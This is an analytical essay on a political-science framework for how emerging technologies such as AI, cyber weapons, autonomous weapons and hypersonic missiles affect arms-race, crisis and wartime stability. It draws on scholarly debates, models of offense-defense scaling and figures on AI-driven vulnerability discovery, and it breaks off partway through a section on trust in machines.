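# Emerging technologies and strategic stability: the Sechser–Narang–Talmadge framework of peacetime, crisis and war

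## What the framework says and where it came from

The Sechser–Narang–Talmadge framework is a way to assess whether a new technology makes war between states more likely or more destructive. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, three political scientists at American universities, set it out in September 2019 as editors of a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. (Neil Narang, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is not the nuclear scholar Vipin Narang.) They ask three questions about a technology: whether it encourages states to race for arms in peacetime, whether it encourages them to strike first in a crisis, and whether it encourages them to escalate once a war has begun.

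All three questions build on ideas that strategists developed for nuclear weapons early in the Cold War.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack is not worth it. A state can threaten to punish the attacker, or it can build defences good enough that the attack would probably fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment, which is a problem because a sensible attacker would first try to destroy the weapons needed to retaliate.

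In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, complained that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Deterrence depends on the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack, which strategists now call second-strike capability. A few dozen missiles on submarines that nobody can find may provide far more of it than hundreds of bombers parked on a few airfields.

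When both rivals have a secure second strike, neither gains by firing first. If one side's forces are vulnerable, both sides have a reason to act quickly, because the stronger side might win by going first and the weaker side might lose its weapons if it waits.

Strategic stability is the usual name for a situation without such pressures. Chyba and Legvold explain in *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War* (2020) that the adjective comes from the weapons, since long-range nuclear missiles are "strategic" because they can reach into an adversary's homeland. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to shape the idea of stability, which came to dominate the field. The historian Benjamin Wilson, whom Francis Gavin quotes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), thinks most of the history of arms-control debate after 1960 could be told as a series of arguments over which policies were stabilizing.

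During the Cold War, "strategic stability" had a fairly narrow meaning. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet experts generally divided it into crisis stability (neither side gains from a nuclear first strike) and arms race stability. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of the term in a joint statement of June 1990. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that the statement tied the term closely to the first-strike problem. The meaning has since broadened. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the New START arms-control talks, identified three broad uses, the narrowest of which covers only the two Cold War components. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), which reports his list, adds that people who want to redefine strategic stability have never agreed on a single replacement.

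### Three kinds of stability

The 2019 editors chose a wide definition that takes in conventional as well as nuclear weapons. Ryan Grauer, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, reviewed the special issue the following May. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports that the editors treat strategic stability as a composite of three things:

- Peacetime stability is the absence of incentives to start or speed up an arms race. The question for a technology is whether one state's purchase gives its rivals a reason to buy, build or copy.
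- Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to strike first when tensions are high. Here the question is whether the technology rewards the side that shoots first or punishes the side that waits.
- Wartime stability is the absence of incentives to escalate violence in a war already under way. The question is whether the technology pushes the combatants towards new targets or worse weapons.

The framework broadens strategic stability by adding wartime stability to the two Cold War categories. The older concept concerned only the first use of a nuclear weapon, while wartime stability covers any escalation in violence, including between armies that keep their nuclear forces out of the fighting.

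All three definitions concern incentives. A state can have an incentive to strike first and still hold back for reasons of politics, fear or conscience, so showing that a weapon harms crisis stability does not show that war will follow. The framework sorts questions and contains no causal claims of its own, such as "faster weapons lead to preemption". The contributors take those claims from older theories, including deterrence theory and the theory of the offense-defense balance, which concerns how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

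### The alarm and the special issue

By 2019 a pessimistic view of new weapons had become common. In Grauer's summary, this view held that artificial intelligence, cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles would spark arms races, tempt states to strike first in crises and make wars more painful for soldiers and civilians. In Washington, people often worried more specifically about the United States' own position. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge (2022) collect examples in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, the book that grew out of the special issue. One think-tank report predicted the most disruptive decade since the early 1980s. Another assumed that any new American technological advantage would last five years at most. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that almost all the important technology would come from the commercial sector,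 where any adversary could get it.

The special issue answered with six research articles:

- Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more.
- Michael Horowitz examines lethal autonomous weapons and the effects of fighting at machine speed.
- Heather Williams looks for arms-control agreements that could limit hypersonic glide vehicles.
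- Tristan Volpe asks how states can show that their 3D printing serves peaceful nuclear programmes.
- Jacquelyn Schneider argues that dependence on vulnerable information networks can give both sides a reason to strike first.
- Talmadge uses Cold War evidence to test whether new technology causes escalation in war.

Grauer counts four of these as studies of peacetime stability and three as studies of crisis stability, with Horowitz and Williams in both groups. Only Talmadge deals directly with war. Grauer thinks the collection's core finding is that the dire predictions about arms races, quick resort to war and inadvertent escalation are not justified. But the collection has only one article on inadvertent escalation, which limits how much reassurance a reader should take from it on that point.

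The 2022 book reprints all six articles and adds three more from the same journal, by Amy Zegart on armed drones and coercion, Rupal Mehta on alliances, and Erik Gartzke on remotely piloted vehicles. Only the introduction and conclusion are new. Sechser and colleagues also group the chapters differently, placing Schneider's article under competition and coercion, though Grauer had read it as a study of crises. In the closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Rubin and Stulberg say emerging technologies have a mixed record of powerful effects on international security.

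### Three reasons for caution

The editors argue against alarm at length in the book's introduction, which rewords the 2019 text. Two of their three reasons closely match sentences that Grauer quotes from the original.

Few technologies transform conflict. Sechser and colleagues grant that the atomic bomb did, by raising the possibility that a confrontation could end a nation's existence. Poison gas, which many people expected to change warfare at once when it appeared in the First World War, proved less practical than ordinary high explosives, easier to counter and less effective. Firearms made little difference to military power until armies worked out tactics for them. Barbed wire and machine guns had an immediate effect, helping to produce the stalemate of the trenches, but they did not bring an age of strong defences and stable deterrence, because the tank could cross the wire and survive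 the guns.

These cases are well chosen, but they were hand-picked, so they don't establish how often a new weapon turns out to matter. The machine gun is also weak support for staying calm about new weapons, because its advantage, though temporary on the scale of military history, lasted long enough to shape a world war.

The editors also argue that new technologies affect the whole international system, whereas much of the writing they criticize asks only whether a technology will help or hurt the United States. By some accounts, nuclear weapons made war less likely among all the great powers, regardless of which was ahead. Ballistic and cruise missiles may have made war more likely, because they cut the time for decisions and raised the possibility of a sudden disarming attack, which puts pressure on every state to act early.

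Some analysts think it matters more who owns a technology than the framework allows. Kroenig (2021) argues that new technology would probably reinforce existing sources of stability if the United States and its allies held it, and that the danger lies in China and Russia gaining an edge, since they want to disrupt the present order. That argument is weakest where an American advantage threatens a rival's second-strike capability, because a government that expects to lose its nuclear forces has a reason to use them early, even if the other side's intentions are peaceful.

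Finally, the same technology can have different and even contradictory effects. Geography, military strategy, domestic politics and the distribution of power all influence what those effects are. The editors give the example of nuclear weapons, which fuelled competition but also gave rivals new ways to cooperate. Scholars still disagree about the net effect more than 75 years later.

Christopher Chyba, a Princeton scientist who works on nuclear policy, gives a clearer example in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020). He considers the Cold War practice of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Putting such a missile in a fixed silo invites attack, because an enemy can hope to destroy many warheads by using one or two. A submarine that nobody can find offers no such target, though the extra warheads may still make the other side more afraid of an overwhelming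 first strike. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference in its effect on stability comes mostly from where the missile is based.

### Grauer's objections

Grauer admires the special issue but doubts that its findings can be combined, partly because the contributors do not share a definition of strategic stability. Williams and Volpe define it by arms racing and crises alone, while Garfinkel and Dafoe seem not to define it. The editors acknowledge that the field has no consensus, so they take an expansive view. Grauer finds this understandable, but it still leaves the reader unsure whether two articles on "strategic stability" are about the same thing.

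The articles mostly examine one technology at a time, whereas armed forces will use them together. This leaves open questions such as how a crisis changes when one side has both hypersonic missiles and a cyberattack that exploits an unknown software flaw, or whether reliable autonomous weapons would make centralized information networks safer or more exposed. Grauer also notes that the underlying models assume well-informed, rational leaders, and wants more attention to politics and human error.

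The deepest problem is that the framework has no rule for combining the three kinds of stability. Grauer's example is the hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that a rocket lifts into the upper atmosphere and that then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Suppose Williams is right that well-made treaties can keep these weapons from disturbing peacetime and crisis stability, but the weapons still escalate a war once it starts. It is then unclear whether strategic stability has declined. Grauer asks whether it requires all three kinds or only one or two, and the special issue does not settle the question.

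Chyba's analysis of the same weapon, published that spring, suggests that this combination could occur. In peacetime the danger is fairly mild, because glide vehicles need flight tests that give rivals warning, and development is slow enough for arms control to keep up. Chyba also questions whether the vehicles would shorten warning times at all in a crisis, since a warhead from an American submarine four thousand kilometres away already arrives in about fourteen minutes. He sees more danger in war, citing the defence analyst Dean Wilkening's argument that a manoeuvring weapon can conceal its target until the last few minutes of flight. If the United States fired such weapons at purely conventional targets in China, Chinese leaders might fear for their nuclear forces and launch them while the American weapons were still in the air.

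The framework has no theory of how peacetime, crisis and war affect one another, which it would need to combine the dangers in each phase into an overall verdict. Weighting each danger by its likelihood would not be enough. A risk that arises only in war would be weighted by the chance of war, but that chance depends partly on crisis stability. Leaders who expect a war to escalate may also back down sooner, or shoot sooner, in the crisis before it.

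### Other ways to divide the problem

Chyba offers a checklist of eleven questions along three axes: how fast a technology advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and how directly it affects decisions in a crisis. One question is whether important progress can be hidden from rivals. Missile defences need visible tests, but a government can advance AI or cyber weapons in secret, and a rival that cannot see this progress will tend to assume the worst. Another is whether an opponent could mistake spying for preparation for a first strike, for example if it found an intruder in its command networks. A third is whether the technology is prone to what sociologists call normal accidents, failures in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for people to step in.

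The checklist is better than the editors' scheme for finding reasons a technology might be dangerous, but the scheme is better for showing when the danger would arise. Using them together takes some care because Chyba defines strategic stability in strictly nuclear terms and divides it into only two parts, crisis stability and arms race stability. For Chyba, crisis stability means that states do not turn to nuclear weapons even in a crisis, which may include a conventional war. The hypersonic strike on China is therefore a failure of crisis stability under Chyba's definition and of wartime stability under the editors' scheme.

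Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, use a still narrower definition, under which strategic stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. They cite the 2019 editors only on what counts as an emerging technology. They are also more pessimistic, arguing that new conventional and cyber weapons may be able to cripple nuclear forces without a nuclear attack, which makes preemption more tempting. They add that these weapons are spreading to more states, which complicates deterrence between pairs of rivals, and that they leave leaders less time to decide, so leaders rely on mental shortcuts. This last argument addresses the human failings that Grauer found missing in 2020.

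Trinkunas and Lin describe three ways the outcome could be better. Defenders may learn to fool the sensors used to find their missiles. States may achieve large military effects without provoking a nuclear response. Advanced conventional arms may be a good enough deterrent for countries without nuclear weapons. Nelson (2025) likewise argues in *Ceci N’Est Pas Une Nuke* that some uses of new technology can strengthen defences and make states less fearful of one another.

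Whether emerging technologies have undermined stability in the war in Ukraine depends on the definition used. Trinkunas and Lin observe that hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and long-range precision strikes have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation there, which they tentatively read as a hopeful sign. But Ukraine developed its own long-range drones and cruise missiles during the war and carried out a bombing campaign against Russian oil infrastructure. Under the broader definition, this widening of violence counts as instability even if it brings no one closer to using a nuclear weapon.

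Roberts (2021) uses a very similar scheme, sorting the field's claims by peacetime, crisis and war, in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, a literature survey from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The survey quotes Horowitz's and Williams's articles from the special issue edited by Sechser, Narang and Talmadge, but does not credit the three editors for the scheme. The survey and its companion bibliography, *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War* (2021), both attribute the phases to the "so-called spectrum of conflict". The editors probably drew on phases already in common use, to which they added a particular incentive for each.

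Without that step, the same labels cover different issues. Roberts places the outbreak of war and the temptation to preempt under war, and reserves crisis for matters such as reading an opponent's intentions, consulting and signalling. Roberts's chapter on war therefore covers Horowitz's warning that fast autonomous weapons could destabilize a crisis, while Grauer lists the warning under crisis stability.

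Roberts found that the literature concentrates on war and pays least attention to peacetime, the reverse of the special issue. He also found that essentially every claim about disruptive effects had produced a counterclaim. For example, some argue that better targeting makes preemption more attractive, while others respond that better ways of hiding and protecting forces make it less so. Similarly, the claim that mixing conventional and nuclear operations raises the risk of nuclear use is countered by the claim that a wider choice of non-nuclear responses lowers it. Roberts warns that these debates may be hard to settle because there is so little real data.

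## How a new technology can start an arms race in peacetime

An arms race can begin even when neither side wants to attack. Suppose a state buys a new weapon purely for protection. Its neighbour notices the change but cannot tell how well the weapon works or what it is for. The neighbour cautiously plans for the worst and builds a similar weapon. The first state now faces a stronger neighbour whose plans it does not know either, so it builds more. Both have spent a lot of money and feel less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

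Some weapons set off this spiral much more easily than others. In a classic 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell weapons meant for attack from weapons meant for defence. A new technology can change either condition.

### Why cheap attacks feed a race

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

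Suppose an attacker must spend $3 to overcome every $1 of defence. When a rival adds $3 million of weapons, a state needs only $1 million to cancel them. If the rival feels threatened by that spending and responds in turn, it needs only about $330,000, and the race soon ends. If the ratio is reversed, the state needs $9 million to cancel the rival's $3 million, the rival then needs $27 million, and so on until one of them runs out of money. Real governments do not calculate this neatly, but the example shows why a technology that makes attacks cheaper can turn a small purchase into a race.

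A larger offensive advantage may not always make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do relatively little damage. The worst case lies in between, where states must arm heavily to deter each other and still fight large wars when deterrence fails. On this view, the most worrying technology is one that removes a strong defensive advantage without giving attackers a decisive one.

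### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

A fixed ratio implies that if $3 million of attack beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this need not be true. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

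To study the problem in general, they use a function that gives an attacker's expected success for any levels of investment by the attacker and the defender. They then increase both investments, keeping the ratio between them fixed, and see how the attacker's success changes.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a land invasion, the defender spreads its army along the front because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate. Suppose the front has ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops to fight usefully, and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker gets 0.8 of a unit past the line. With two units each, it gets 1.2 past. With five units each, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and no attacking troops get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call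 this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because as both armies grow, the added troops help the attacker at first and then help the defender once it can cover every weak point.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker gains a "zero day" by finding a flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. If the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero days.

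Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the defenders miss, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1. It rises to 25 when *p* is 0.5, because both sides find many flaws but often different ones. It falls back to 9 when *p* is 0.9, because the defenders miss so few.

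Missiles probably don't follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself by shooting down incoming missiles. If each interceptor works half the time and every missile that gets past one hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. The defender could reverse this trend only by firing enough interceptors to stop every missile, and long before then the interceptors would start getting in each other's way. Drones might avoid this problem, since a defensive swarm could hover around the target, coordinate its movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that swarms will follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern.

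Where the pattern holds, the model implies that an arms race could eventually make both sides safer, although the paper does not include this conclusion. The two sides would first have to get through the stage at which attacks work best, and they might start a war before they did.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The cyber model assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once a defender finds it. In practice somebody also has to fix it. If defenders fix a share *r* of the flaws they find, the number attackers can use becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *p* × *r*):

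| Share of found flaws fixed (*r*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.5 | about 10 | about 38 | about 50 |
| 0.05 | about 10 | about 49 | about 86 |

Better discovery eventually helps defenders if they fix everything they find, but if they fix less than half, every improvement in discovery gives attackers more to exploit.

Finding software flaws now takes much less work because of AI. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organizations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a running count,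 which can be used to roughly estimate *r*.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck. After seven months, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed, against 4,866 that maintainers had received but not yet fixed. That puts *r* at about 0.04. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

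The true share is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that the 217 are part of a group of 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, so the 629 are about 12 percent. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 out of 1,596, or about 6 percent. The share has doubled in five months, but with *r* at 0.12 and *p* at 0.9, attackers in the example could still use about 80 flaws out of 100.

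Not every report deserves a fix, however. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. But even if half of the 5,087 reports were worthless, the share fixed would rise only to about a quarter. The share fixed also overstates progress, because Anthropic holds many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report, and a released patch doesn't protect users who don't install it.

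Open-source projects may also be unrepresentative of other software developers. In May, Anthropic described much faster work by large companies on their own products. Palo Alto Networks had shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures don't include the number of flaws still waiting to be fixed, so we can't calculate *r* from them. But they suggest that a defender with money and control over its own code can get much closer to the favourable case than a volunteer can.

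Another possible comfort is that AI tools may all find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender, because it leaves attackers with fewer flaws that only they know about. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are increasingly turning up the same flaws. This doesn't prove that the tools search in similar ways, since two unrelated searches also overlap more as each gets better. Overlap also helps very little when fixes are slow. If both sides found the same 90 flaws and defenders fixed 12 percent of them, attackers could still use 79, compared with 80 when the searches are unrelated.

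Anthropic draws a similar conclusion. It used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, because it assumed nobody else was likely to find it in the meantime. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

So far attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck knows of only two cases of exploitation among 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is reassuring about criminals who exploit published flaws, but less reassuring about governments, which may keep a zero day secret for years. As long as fixes lag this far behind discovery, a government has good reason to invest in finding flaws it can use in attacks, and to assume that its rivals are doing the same.

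### When restraint is possible

States can sometimes stop the spiral by agreement if each can check what the other is doing. In his article in the 2019 special issue, Tristan Volpe considers 3D printing, which can make parts for a nuclear weapons programme as well as many harmless things. In Grauer's summary, Volpe thinks the problem is manageable because experts know well what making a nuclear weapon involves. A state with peaceful aims can accept intrusive inspections, buy its most important components from abroad, or have a third country vouch for it. These signals are believable because they would hamper a state that secretly wanted a bomb. Its foreign supplier, for example, could cut it off.

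Heather Williams is also fairly hopeful about hypersonic glide vehicles, but thinks identical fixed limits for every country are unlikely to work because they ignore each country's political reasons for wanting the weapon. She proposes asymmetric agreements, in which the parties accept different limits and can adjust them over time. One could imagine Russia capping its gliders in return for limits on the American missile defences that gliders can evade. Such a deal is harder to negotiate than an equal ceiling, and Grauer reports that Williams expects it to take more effort than earlier arms control did.

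Nelson would restrict the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers. She judges cyber weapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons by whether they favour the defence and whether observers can tell defensive versions from offensive ones. She concludes that all four could contribute to stability, especially if qualitative limits accompany their spread. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some reason to be wary of numerical limits. A ceiling on the size of drone swarms might hold both sides at the point where attackers do best, although a ceiling on anti-ship missiles should mean fewer hits.

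Limits on a weapon's quality are hardest to check when that quality depends on software. An inspector can count drones, but whether a drone chooses its own targets depends on code that its owner can change overnight. Michael Horowitz made a broader version of this point about military AI in 2019. As Grauer recounts it, governments do not know how well autonomous weapons will perform, and they cannot see how far their rivals have got because so much AI research also has civilian uses. This uncertainty makes a binding agreement very hard to write. It can also drive an arms race if fear of what others are building outweighs officers' reluctance to field unproven machines. Horowitz thought this unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term.

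Seven years later, verification is still difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and attempts to read a model's behaviour from its internal workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Meanwhile, defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, which suggests that the military reluctance Horowitz described is a weaker restraint than it was. Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits.

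### Whether it matters who is ahead

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, thinks this reasoning pays too little attention to which states are involved. The security dilemma treats them as interchangeable, each frightened by the other. He favors a Western lead because he thinks China and Russia, unlike the West, want to overturn the existing order.

Kroenig's argument is partly historical. In the data he cites, Moscow started 13 of the 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. The United States had a commanding military lead after the Cold War but did not use it to attack a nuclear-armed great power. Kroenig also cites research that finds war more common between evenly matched states, which would make a clear lead safer than a balance. He therefore recommends that democracies invest more, use export controls to keep the technology from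 Russia and China, and use arms control mainly to preserve the current distribution of power.

If Kroenig is right about Chinese and Russian aims, the security dilemma is a poor guide to dealing with them. A government that wants its neighbour's territory will not become peaceful because others hold back, and may take their restraint as an opportunity. But a Western lead avoids the dilemma only if Beijing and Moscow believe the leading state is harmless, and export controls designed to keep them behind are unlikely to persuade them. Past American restraint is some evidence that the United States is harmless, but both governments also have to plan for future presidents. Scholars disagree about whether such reassurance is possible. Defensive realists think a state may be able to infer a rival's intentions from the forces it builds, while offensive realists think aggressors have too much reason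 to hide what they want (Blagden 2021, *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*).

Kroenig accepts that the result might be an arms race, but is more worried that Russia or China will come to believe it can win a war. Those priorities are defensible, though his policy could protect crisis stability at the expense of peacetime stability. The choice depends largely on whether ambition or fear drives the other side, and a military build-up is weak evidence either way. Kroenig says China's nuclear arsenal could double or even quadruple within a decade, and he counts this growth among the reasons to worry about escalation. But a government with no plans for conquest might build the same weapons if it feared that American technology would soon threaten its small nuclear force.

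## How AI and autonomy change the incentive to strike first in a crisis

Leaders in a crisis may have only hours to decide whether to attack. Two governments that both want peace can still see an advantage in striking first. In the 2019 special issue, Jacquelyn Schneider explains how computers can create that advantage.

Satellites, data links and guided weapons help a military find and hit targets faster than its enemies can. Officers then plan around the network these systems form, until their forces can hardly fight without it. This dependence gives an enemy more to gain by breaking the network, a problem Schneider calls the capability/vulnerability paradox.

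When a state relies on a handful of satellites and data centres, a weaker rival has a reason to strike first. The rival would probably lose a long war, but might avoid defeat by disabling them in the first hour. The stronger state knows this, so it may attack first while its network still works. The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* describes both incentives and concludes that digital dependence could make crises more precarious. In an earlier version of the argument, published by the think tank CNAS (2016), the United States can either build the most capable military possible and accept the vulnerability, or give up some capability to make an unwanted war less likely.

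### Why the shape of a network matters

In a centralized network, most information passes through a few hubs, and losing one can cut off everything connected to it. A dispersed network has many small nodes with several routes between them, so messages can go around the damage. An attacker who would have to destroy hundreds of nodes has less to gain by striking first. According to Grauer's summary of the 2019 article, crises are more stable when both sides rely on dispersed networks. Militaries still centralize their networks because it is cheaper and faster, and makes control easier.

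Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, applies this reasoning to nuclear forces. She adds a second consideration, which is whether nuclear and conventional forces share the same network. Each combination carries a different main risk:

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate nuclear network | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |
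| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |

If nuclear forces have their own centralized network, an attacker can be fairly sure that a cyberattack will cripple them for some time, which makes a first strike tempting. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack those hubs just to win a conventional battle and leave the other side fearing for its nuclear weapons. A dense shared network is harder to cripple, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider derives these hypotheses from network theory and does not test them against a set of real crises.

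Real nuclear forces mix these types. Missile warning used to depend on a few satellites. Advanced militaries now have so many sensors that disabling one achieves little, but the data go to a few processing centres that also serve conventional forces. Governments centralize command because they want very few people to be able to order a launch. Schneider considers command posts the hardest targets to hack and the most dangerous if hacked.

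She thinks false data is a more likely problem than a network outage. An intruder who altered a little information could make operators distrust everything on their screens. If nuclear forces were already on alert and local commanders had authority to launch, the confusion might lead to an accidental launch. But she notes that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

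### Speed and doubt

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Horowitz focuses on how these weapons can act faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on his 2019 article.

Speed increases the incentive to strike first, because if autonomous weapons could destroy an opponent's forces within minutes, a government that waited might have nothing left to respond with. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

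Having less control over weapons can make leaders more reluctant to strike first. According to Grauer, Horowitz argues that leaders may doubt their own weapons' reliability and may not know what rules the enemy's weapons will follow when attacked. A strike meant to be limited could trigger a response that no officer on the other side chose. But this restraint may be fragile. Better testing would remove a government's doubts about its own weapons without reducing the advantage of speed, so more reliable weapons could make a crisis less stable.

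A state might try to deter an attack by promising to retaliate automatically. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel can win, but only if the other driver sees it fly out of the window. A state would struggle to show that it had really given up control, because automation is software. It could end up with the danger of automatic retaliation and little of the deterrent benefit.

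### Four routes to nuclear instability

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out four ways AI could weaken nuclear stability and gives reasons to doubt each. He thinks the military use of AI in nuclear systems is too new for anyone to settle the matter with evidence.

The danger in early warning is that people will believe a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he had a "funny feeling" in his gut and correctly reported a malfunction.

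Oko did not use machine learning, but AI could make such errors harder to catch. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated nuclear attacks because there are no records of real ones. An enemy might also hack or fool the system. If officers trusted it completely, a government might remove the person in Petrov's position, or that person might defer to the machine.

Horowitz doubts that militaries would automate warning that far, because they test important systems strictly and want full control over their most destructive weapons. Faster detection could even help by giving leaders a few more minutes to think. Display design also matters. Oko's sensors had detected flashes of light, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that operators would have been less likely to blindly trust a screen that displayed "flash" than one that displayed a missile strike warning.

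Governments also differ over which error they fear more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real surprise attack. China is investing in AI to help its forces recognize such an attack sooner. A more sensitive warning system usually produces more false alarms, so two countries with the same technology could run quite different risks.

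AI could also help an enemy find the missiles and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined the drones' images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in narrow passages could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might use its weapons early.

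However, an attacker that found a launcher would still have to destroy it. To destroy them all, it would have to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the targets before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. His reply gives an attacker more reason to hesitate than it gives a defender to feel safe, because a government that cannot tell how well its rival tracks submarines may assume the worst.

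Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles raise a more direct problem of control. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian underwater drone, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear warhead. In theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years with nobody on board to judge whether something had gone wrong. But vehicles that stay out for months could make retaliation more certain for a country with few nuclear weapons, which would ease the pressure to use those weapons early. Horowitz expects most governments to reject such vehicles if they mean less control, though he admits Russia is a large exception.

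Even AI with no role in nuclear forces could put pressure on nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. Leaders who feared losing within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they received warning of an attack. Haste also encourages intuitive judgments. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. This is his least convincing reply, because a plan for defeat does not give leaders time to think, and he concedes that the problem gets harder when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

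### How much people trust the machine

Horowitz thinks these arguments may each be right at different times, because trust in a technology changes. He describes three stages.

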